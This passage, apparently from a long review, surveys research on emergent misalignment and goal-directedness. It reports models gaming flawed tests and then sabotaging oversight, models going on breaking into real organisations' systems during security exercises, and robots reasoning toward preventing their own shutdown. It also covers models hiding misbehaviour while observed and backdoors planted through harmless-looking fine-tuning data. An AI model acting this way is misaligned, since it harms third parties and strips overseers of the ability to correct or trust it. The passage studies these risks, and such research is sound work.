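In a follow-up, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that the narrow training data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

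Another experiment used 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography but are each harmless on their own, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Every question asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. When prompted to use the format, the model took on Hitler's identity and gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Otherwise it behaved normally and identified itself as ChatGPT. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, and their model called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies when asked its name in that format. 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

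A reviewer checking those 90 answers one at a time would have found no reason to remove any of them. The model could connect them only because it had learned in earlier training whose biography they fit. Broad training helped robots and image networks cope with change, but here it supplied the knowledge that made a strange generalisation possible.

### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

In both of these studies, the researchers wrote the data to see what effect it would have. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used rewards to train a model on real programming tasks from the company's own training. Some of the tasks had flawed tests that a program could pass without doing the work. The researchers had first given the model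 information about such exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them on its own.

The model learned to exploit the tests because the reward encouraged it to, which is specification gaming. But it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted through tools.

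When the training prompts gave the model permission to exploit the tests, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This result and the one with openly requested insecure code suggest that the effect depends on what an action implies about whoever performs it, as well as on the action itself.

Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in a model that had learned to exploit rewards on real coding tasks. They found more deception and sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference.

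### The persona account

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its initial training, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens one of them. This is another case of underspecification, because the 6,000 insecure answers fit the rules "put flaws in code" and "act like someone who means harm" equally well.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable kind of text. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 that looked most promising. They then strengthened these one at a time in the original model and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

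One of the ten, which the researchers labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which had been trained on different subjects. The suppression is better evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through this feature, because it isn't surprising that a search through a thousand candidates found some that could produce bad behaviour.

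Wang and colleagues also used rewards to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to give wrong advice or insecure code. It too became misaligned. A reward contains no text to copy, so it carries far less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers infer that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of a misaligned character. In its written reasoning, a misaligned version sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

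Researchers have since tried to find where these features come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates them and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They also strengthened single features in four open models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings, including one in which separately trained models changed in nearly the same internal direction.

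This would also explain why models don't just learn the narrow rule. Dubiński and colleagues cite research by Soligo and colleagues in which fine-tuning produced broad misalignment by default. If a character already exists in the model, strengthening it may take less change than building a new rule that applies only to code. Networks trained on pictures of digits and cars had a similar bias toward the easiest cue.

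### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads from the fine-tuning data as any learned behaviour would, and weakens with distance from that data. They say talk of an evil persona obscures this ordinary process.

They measured the distance inside the model as it was before fine-tuning. A prompt x produces a list of numbers h(x) in one of the model's middle layers. If μ is the average of these lists over the fine-tuning prompts, the distance is

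d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice, which gave 12 combinations of model and data. They then asked each one 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots and that could be answered harmfully. Distance and the harmfulness of the answers had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so the prompts nearest to the training data usually drew the worst answers. In the original models, the correlation was close to zero.

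The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before computing it, which removes much of the scatter, and they report the result from the layer where it was strongest. The pattern did hold across many layers.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in both cases, by an average of 52.5%. The internal change also isn't always shared between models. Models fine-tuned on medical and financial advice had changed in similar directions, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

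These results are evidence against a single "evil" direction that every kind of bad data strengthens, but they are weaker evidence against the persona account in general. Li and colleagues also told unmodified models to act evil, and report no consistent relation between the harmfulness of the answers and distance. The average correlation was −0.08, but it varied widely between models. In Olmo, an open model, the correlation was nearly the same under an evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona that becomes stronger when a prompt resembles the training data would also produce the distance pattern. The accounts may describe one process at different levels, with personas supplying the content of the behaviour and similarity determining where it appears.

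### Whether the measurements hold up

Other critics accept that fine-tuning has some effect but doubt the published rates. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers several times, changing only the judging model and small details such as whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of a few points between studies may therefore be due entirely to scoring methods rather than to the models.

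They also fine-tuned a small open model on data that was odd but harmless. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5% were. Any unusual fine-tuning might weaken a model's earlier safety training a little, so a 5% rate after training on harmful data is weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment. GPT-4o's 20% rate is harder to explain this way, especially since its two control models stayed normal.

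There is a similar dispute about recovery. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery, after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, but their result suggests that the effect of fine-tuning can depend on a property of the data that nobody meant to vary.

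### How much depends on the model

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets with the same settings, which makes it possible to compare them. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

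A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, half of the worst possible increase. For 12 of the 13 data sets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the control models hardly shifted.

| Model | Average shift | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
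| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't explain the order. The two newest models shifted least, but newer models may not be safer. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left the main mechanism in 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so it may have learned less. The most affected model also lost the most general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. Each combination had only one training run, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary with the random seed.

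After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the study that started this line of research. The study's original result therefore did not appear in these models under these settings. The same models did shift by 0.18 on discrimination, a change that did not show up on the eight questions.

Some of the variation between models follows from how thoroughly each one learned the bad behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the rate of unsafe answers on the subject of the fine-tuning, p_in, with the rate on another subject, p_out. Over five models and many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

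Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time, and raising the first rate to 84% would raise the second to 50%.

The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads from the training subject to another. From extreme sports, the training subject, to medicine, β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the rest. It was usually lower when the researchers adjusted only a model's last three layers than when they adjusted only the first three. Excessive flattery, the other behaviour they studied, spread almost completely whichever layers they adjusted.

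### How much depends on the prompt

A model can pass every ordinary test and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contains a detail related to its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

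| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

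The cue for the mixed data was an instruction, harmless in itself, to put the answer in a programming template. The last row qualifies one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that was openly requested looked normal except when a question came with a note about preparing a class, while GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

Some cues would be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, hoping the model would adopt the persona only when given that instruction. This mostly worked when the instruction was absent, but the persona returned in many replies when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

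Even meaningless additions to a question can change how harmful a model's answers are. In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues added a few random words or word fragments to the end of the eight standard questions and recorded the average harmfulness of 30 answers to each version. In four fine-tuned models, these averages varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. These models had already learned bad behaviour, so the result doesn't imply that an ordinary chatbot is as sensitive to unusual wording.

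Whether a tester finds misalignment in these studies therefore depends on which prompts they try. A tester who doesn't know what a model's fine-tuning data contained has little idea which words to include. Gopher's needless questions also came from a pattern in its examples, but that pattern was visible in the prompt.

### Practice systems and real ones

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was reachable because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the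 environment.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced the incidents to six of them, or about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't show how likely a model was to attack a real system once it found one, because the disclosure doesn't include how many runs came across a real system.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that everything was simulated. Its actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a company it hadn't targeted. The third, an internal research model, also broke into a real system, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

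A distribution shift explains much of this. In a security exercise, every system within reach is normally a legitimate target, and realistic details don't indicate a mistake. Here, similar observations called for a different action, much as the same photograph of a soft drink calls for a different name in another state. The false prompt made the change harder to notice. Mythos 5 treated the date on the computers, 2026, as evidence that the scene was staged, an easy error for a model whose training text came mostly from earlier years.

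But the shift doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised the real system. Training that rewarded persistence might explain it. Rewarding a model only for completing tasks, and never for stopping when a task has become improper, does little to teach it when to stop. Mythos 5 also went to such lengths that Anthropic judged its behaviour less than ideal, whatever the model believed, and said it would focus more training on this.

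This second explanation is still a conjecture, because the disclosure has no information about what the models' training had rewarded. The models' instructions were to find the information, with no limits on where to look, and this could also account for some of the persistence. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that rewards for exploiting flawed tests can have wide effects, but nothing in the disclosure indicates that this happened here.

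Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and reports no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It says the models used a connection someone had left open and did not deliberately try to escape, whereas Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that they "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic's account relies on its own reading of mostly unpublished transcripts, though the company was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

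A distribution shift best fits the evidence on why the attacks began. The evidence on why they continued is consistent with a shift combined with learned persistence, but it can't distinguish learned persistence from simply following the task. The newest model's decision to stop is encouraging, but that model was given a different exercise from the other two. A fairer comparison would use the same exercise for all three models, with a true description of the network in some runs and a false one in others. Testing the role of rewards would also require two versions of one model, only one of which had been rewarded for stopping.

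## Does competence at a task make a system dangerously goal-directed?

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own when they broke into real systems. Some researchers still expect capable AI systems to seek resources and resist shutdown, because doing so would help with almost any task. If they are right, a system could be dangerous just because it is good at its job, even in familiar conditions. A separate concern is that when conditions change, a system may do something unforeseen without pursuing any goal.

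### The argument from competence

The simplest version of the argument has three premises:

1. A system that does a task well is pursuing an outcome.
2. Most outcomes are easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown.
3. A system that pursues an outcome takes the steps that make it more likely.

Therefore a system that does a task well will seek resources and try to prevent its own shutdown.

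Philosophers call the idea behind this argument instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful as means, or instruments, so their plans would converge on them.

The argument works only if "pursuing" an outcome means being goal-directed, which is to pick actions for their effect on the outcome and find new means when the old ones are blocked. If "pursuing" means only that the system's actions usually lead to the outcome, the first premise is true of every competent system, including the camera that sorts apples. But the third premise is then false, because the camera takes no steps to make good sorting more likely.

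Success at a simple task doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. An agent trained by reward can score well by repeating what has worked, without estimating what its actions lead to. For example, the robot arm closed on nothing after researchers removed the bottle, whereas a goal-directed arm would have looked for it.

Some learned systems choose actions by their consequences. A chess program that looks ahead compares the positions its moves would lead to, and it finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. More computing power would help it win, but it never tries to get any because it can only choose chess moves. To seek resources or prevent a shutdown, a system also needs some information about them and a way to affect them.

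### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public argument about this question among several well-known AI researchers. A later *review of debate on instrumental convergence* dates it to around 2019. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

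In Russell's example, the robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the chance that the person intervenes. Then the robot's expected reward is

1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing is better for any p above zero. Nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power, but, as Russell told an interviewer, it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

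The arithmetic is correct, but small additions to the example change the answer. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot presses it only when p, the chance of a shutdown, is greater than c. Similarly, if pressing the button takes one step and each step of delay reduces the value of the coffee by 1%, the expected reward for pressing falls by 1%, so the robot presses the button only when p is above 1%.

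LeCun mainly replied that any sensible designer would include such a penalty, and could add others later if the robot misbehaved. He added that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once the coffee has arrived. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in any realistic setting, since they would retaliate. He said a robot too powerful to worry about retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid, which is a fair answer to the force field argument. On Zador's point about realistic settings, Russell had claimed only that pressing the button was optimal in the example as he defined it.

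Russell and LeCun mainly disagreed about whether designers will get the objective right. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had once chosen what to show people by how often they clicked. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped doing this, and Russell took the change as proof that a competent company had deployed the wrong objective on a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook did choose a bad objective and its engineers were able to replace it. However, they could replace it because the software did nothing to stop them, and Russell worries about systems that would prevent such changes.

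The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving this problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

This does not show that competence at fetching coffee leads to pressing the button. Russell's robot presses it because it has full information about the person, the switch and the button, and calculates the best plan. A robot that learned to fetch coffee in a kitchen where nobody ever switched it off would have had no reason to learn about any of these. A robot that trained in Russell's kitchen and occasionally tried the button would learn to press it, but that would be ordinary trained behaviour. Russell's robot is dangerous even without a distribution shift, because its reward leaves out something people care about.

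### Whether coherence implies goals

There is also a more abstract argument that capable systems will be goal-directed. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. After three swaps, it has its original fruit and three fewer pennies. Mathematicians have proved that an agent with no inconsistencies of this kind acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. On this view, a highly capable system would presumably avoid such obvious waste, so it should behave as if it maximised some utility function and would therefore be goal-directed.

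Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the sphere game, objected that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one the creature would in fact take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

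A system that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that rewards only twitching. We therefore can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises a utility function, and we certainly can't conclude that it will gather resources. To be dangerous, it must maximise a utility function that depends on the state of the world, not just on its own movements.

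Grace accepts that every behaviour is compatible with coherence but thinks the conclusion goes too far. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. It constrains both what happens inside a system and what an observer sees.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse deal than the original. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program internally just has preferences for a better membership and for more money, and weights them differently at each step, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and there is a reason to correct it.

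Grace describes three ways systems could come to have more coherent preferences: a system might revise its own, its makers might revise them, or more coherent systems might outcompete the others. She expects revision to leave a system's preferences much the same, only more coherent. For example, a system that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a preference for an exact sequence of trades. Since coherent systems waste less effort, they should also pursue their goals more forcefully.

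This is an argument for a tendency of unknown strength, and Grace doesn't claim it settles what advanced AI will be like. She notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a system with nothing resembling preferences.

Shah's objection refutes the claim that coherence alone implies danger, but Grace's reply preserves a weaker claim, which is least convincing for simple tasks. An agent that wins at Pong by following the opponent's paddle loses few points to this habit, so further training or competition has little waste to remove. The pressure Grace describes should be greater where habits often fail and each failure causes a large loss.

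### From useful to catastrophic

Even for a system that is plainly goal-directed, power might be useful without the system seeking it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal realisation*: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
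- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that does pursue something useful won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get it. Most people pursue money to some extent, for instance by working for a salary, but very few want to rule the world.

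Thorstad is responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument is more careful than the one from simple competence. For it to hold, people must build powerful agents that plan, aligning these agents with human wishes must be much harder than building them, and people must deploy misaligned ones anyway. Some of those agents must then seek power, and their power-seeking must grow into a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence doesn't give the later steps enough support. He says the same of a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is meant to show that for most reward functions, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

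One objection to the comparison with people is that Thorstad's scruples limit what he will do for money, while a system trained only for results might have none. He answers that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes. To test this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

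Thorstad's example is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can state a principle and then act against it, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's security exercise. But it does count against one old worry, that a machine will take an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people meant.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give instrumental convergence more weight and include it among their reasons for doubting that alignment will succeed. Thorstad claims that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit. That leaves open how likely such pursuit is, so his criticism doesn't refute their view.

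### Hard tasks

The premise that competence means pursuing an outcome is much more plausible for hard tasks. Suppose people ask a system to find a cure for some cancer. They can describe the result they want but not the steps, because nobody knows them. Experiments will fail for unexpected reasons, and the system will need facts and techniques that were missing from its training, so it can't have memorised a response to every obstacle. To succeed reliably, it has to choose its next step by working out what would help it reach the result, which is close to the definition of being goal-directed.

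A fixed rule is enough to sort apples, because the same situation recurs thousands of times a day. Competence is therefore stronger evidence of goal-directedness when a task contains more unforeseen obstacles, and even a perfect score on a task with none is almost no evidence of it.

A system could solve hard tasks while searching only among permitted actions, just as people manage difficult projects while obeying laws and keeping promises. Those who think hard tasks are dangerous reply that a simple prohibition is easy to get around. A system forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead someone by choosing which truths to mention. A rule against misleading people would close this gap, but it is much harder to teach and to check. Developers could also limit how far ahead a system plans, for example by having a person set a new task each day, although a very capable system could do a lot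 of harm in a day.

Language models that act through tools already show some persistence when they meet obstacles, as Mythos 5 did in the security exercise. Its goal came from its instructions, so the case is evidence of goal-directed work on an assigned task, but not that the model had acquired a lasting goal or a desire for power.

### Two questions, four combinations

A goal-directed system may or may not behave as intended outside its training distribution, and the same is true of a system that is not goal-directed.

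| | Behaves as intended out of distribution | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not goal-directed | A formula with the right repetition built in gives correct answers far from its data | A Pong agent plays no better than chance when the opponent is invisible |
| Goal-directed | A route planner tuned in one city finds the quickest way round a closed road in another | The agent in the sphere game keeps steering after a partner that leads it into penalties |

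The Pong agent fails completely, but it doesn't try to bring the opponent's paddle back or gain control of anything outside the game. The imagined route planner carries its goal over perfectly, since it still heads for the destination the driver chose. The sphere agent is goal-directed only in the modest sense that it gets around obstacles to keep up with its partner.

Strange behaviour in new conditions therefore isn't a sign of a hidden goal, and a system can behave reliably there and still have an unsafe goal. The route planner could be perfectly reliable yet send heavy traffic past a school if its makers had asked only for speed.

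The two claims also need different evidence. The tests with altered Atari games, moved cameras and pixelated photographs measure how much of a skill remains after a change, but they provide very little evidence about whether a system would seek resources. To find out whether a system is goal-directed, researchers have to change which actions lead to the goal and see whether the system switches to them.

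Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to reach a goal square in small mazes, which it received as text with every wall visible. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Fetching the key is the kind of useful intermediate step that instrumental convergence describes, and here it was harmless.

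The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Its mistakes were rare, but 75% of them were moves towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. With only about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be chance.

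A purely goal-directed agent would have ignored a useless key, so the model seems to combine real planning with a habit of going for keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't fully settle whether a system is goal-directed. An agent may miss its goal because it lacks ability, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well when that serves its goal. So they also trained small decoding programs on the model's internal activity. These recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. This is good evidence that the model is goal-directed inside a maze, but not evidence about whether it would pursue goals elsewhere.

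### Where the two questions meet

The risks combine when goal misgeneralisation occurs in a capable planner, because the planner can plan around people's attempts to correct it, as it would any other obstacle to its goal.

No experiment on goal misgeneralisation described so far comes close to this. The CoinRun agent that missed its coin kept jumping against a wall and never tried anything else. Thorstad emphasises this gap. Many of the known examples use very simple systems, and he expects the range of possible errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations. He writes that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

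GPT-OSS-20B was told what keys and doors were for, but it still sometimes went out of its way for a useless key. Being able to explain the intended goal doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. But the detour was short and the model nearly always reached its goal, which supports Thorstad's view that known errors of this kind are small.

The size of the error matters because almost any system will have slightly wrong goals. Thorstad imagines one that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. It would be misaligned in a strict sense, but it wouldn't overthrow a government to promote tea. A catastrophe would require a system that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything. Small goal shifts in new conditions are not yet evidence of errors that large.

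A model might also behave well only while someone is observing it. Suppose a model that plans has an unintended goal and can tell when it is being tested. If bad behaviour in a test would lead to retraining, and retraining would change its goal, then behaving well in tests helps it reach that goal later. The move from testing to real use is then a distribution shift that the model can detect. Passing 10,000 tests would show that it rarely misbehaves while observed, but not how it will behave afterwards.

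A difference between behaviour in tests and in use doesn't prove that a model is behaving well strategically during tests. For example, a learned association with fish is enough to explain why the model trained on poisonous recipes gave bad answers when a user mentioned a fishing trip. To behave well strategically, a model needs a goal that extends beyond the test, some knowledge of how people respond to failures, and enough planning ability to use that knowledge in pursuing the goal. An agent that has learned to repeat whatever earned points in one video game has none of these.

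### Are the errors systematic or scattered?

If capable systems tended to pursue wrong goals, one might expect their errors to point consistently in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They usually gave a model the same question or task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers then calculated error-incoherence, their term for variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are completely scattered.

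A pass-or-fail test shows how the measure works. Suppose a model's program passes the test in a share a of attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the average squared error is 1 − a. The bias² is (1 − a)² and the variance is a(1 − a), so the error-incoherence is

a(1 − a) / (1 − a) = a.

A model that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9. The measure shows how repeatable the failures are, but not why they happen.

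The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive. A model's errors were more scattered when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had more scattered errors but about the same accuracy.

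Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as scattered, but this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

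In a summary of this work, Hägele and colleagues call the link between long tasks and scattered errors their most robust finding. They take it as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, and scattered failures could be dangerous too.

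Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This doesn't help much when a model runs a power plant, because its actions can't be undone and tried again.

The work soon drew criticism from RobertM, who objects in the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure is a share of the error and ignores its size. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, even if it hardly ever failed. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the original summary exaggerated the results for larger models. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was closer to consistency of errors across attempts. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing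 had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

The comparison within questions is also in doubt. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, points out that a model might lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information it needs and still choose badly. Only the last resembles a wrong goal. The post suggests repeating the important information just before the model decides, to see which failures disappear, but gives no results.

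A commenter under RobertM's post offered the best defence of the measure. A skilled system with a wrong goal should usually make the same error each time, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin, so scattered errors are some evidence against a wrong goal. RobertM answered that a model hiding its goal would look friendly and make a few scattered mistakes while anyone was measuring it.

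Both points are reasonable. The measurements suggest that when the tested models failed at long tasks, they were often not pursuing anything consistently. They are much weaker evidence about goals that cause no errors in the tests, either because the model conceals them or because they agree with the intended goal there. On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that always runs right also gets the coin, so its few failures would mostly be collisions with obstacles it misjudged. Those errors would probably look scattered too, and they wouldn't show what the agent does when somebody moves the coin.

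## How far behaviour outside training can be predicted

According to the argument for caution, good behaviour in new conditions is not assured, because nobody can deduce it from training and test results. This doesn't show that the behaviour is unpredictable. Doctors can't deduce how a patient will respond to a drug, but they can often forecast it from how similar patients responded, and learned systems might be predictable in the same way.

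### What theory guarantees

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two possible answers. If a program f gives wrong answers at one rate in its training conditions and at another in new ones, then

error_new(f) ≤ error_train(f) + d/2 + λ.

The middle term measures how distinguishable the two sets of conditions are. Take any two rules the program could have learned and compare how often they disagree in each set of conditions. The largest difference that any such pair shows is d/2. To get λ, take the single rule with the lowest total error over both sets of conditions. That total is λ. (A further term, which shrinks as the samples grow, covers the uncertainty in estimating d.)

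The proof compares f with the best single rule, g. Wherever f is wrong in the new conditions, either g is wrong too or f disagrees with g. So f's error there is at most g's error plus the rate at which f and g disagree. This disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher than in training. In training, f and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

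Suppose the apple camera mislabels 1% of held-out pictures from its own shed, and the packer wants to use it at another. She can estimate d without labelling any new apples, by training a second program to tell which shed a picture came from. If that program is wrong a share e of the time, the estimate of d/2 is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20% gives 0.6, so

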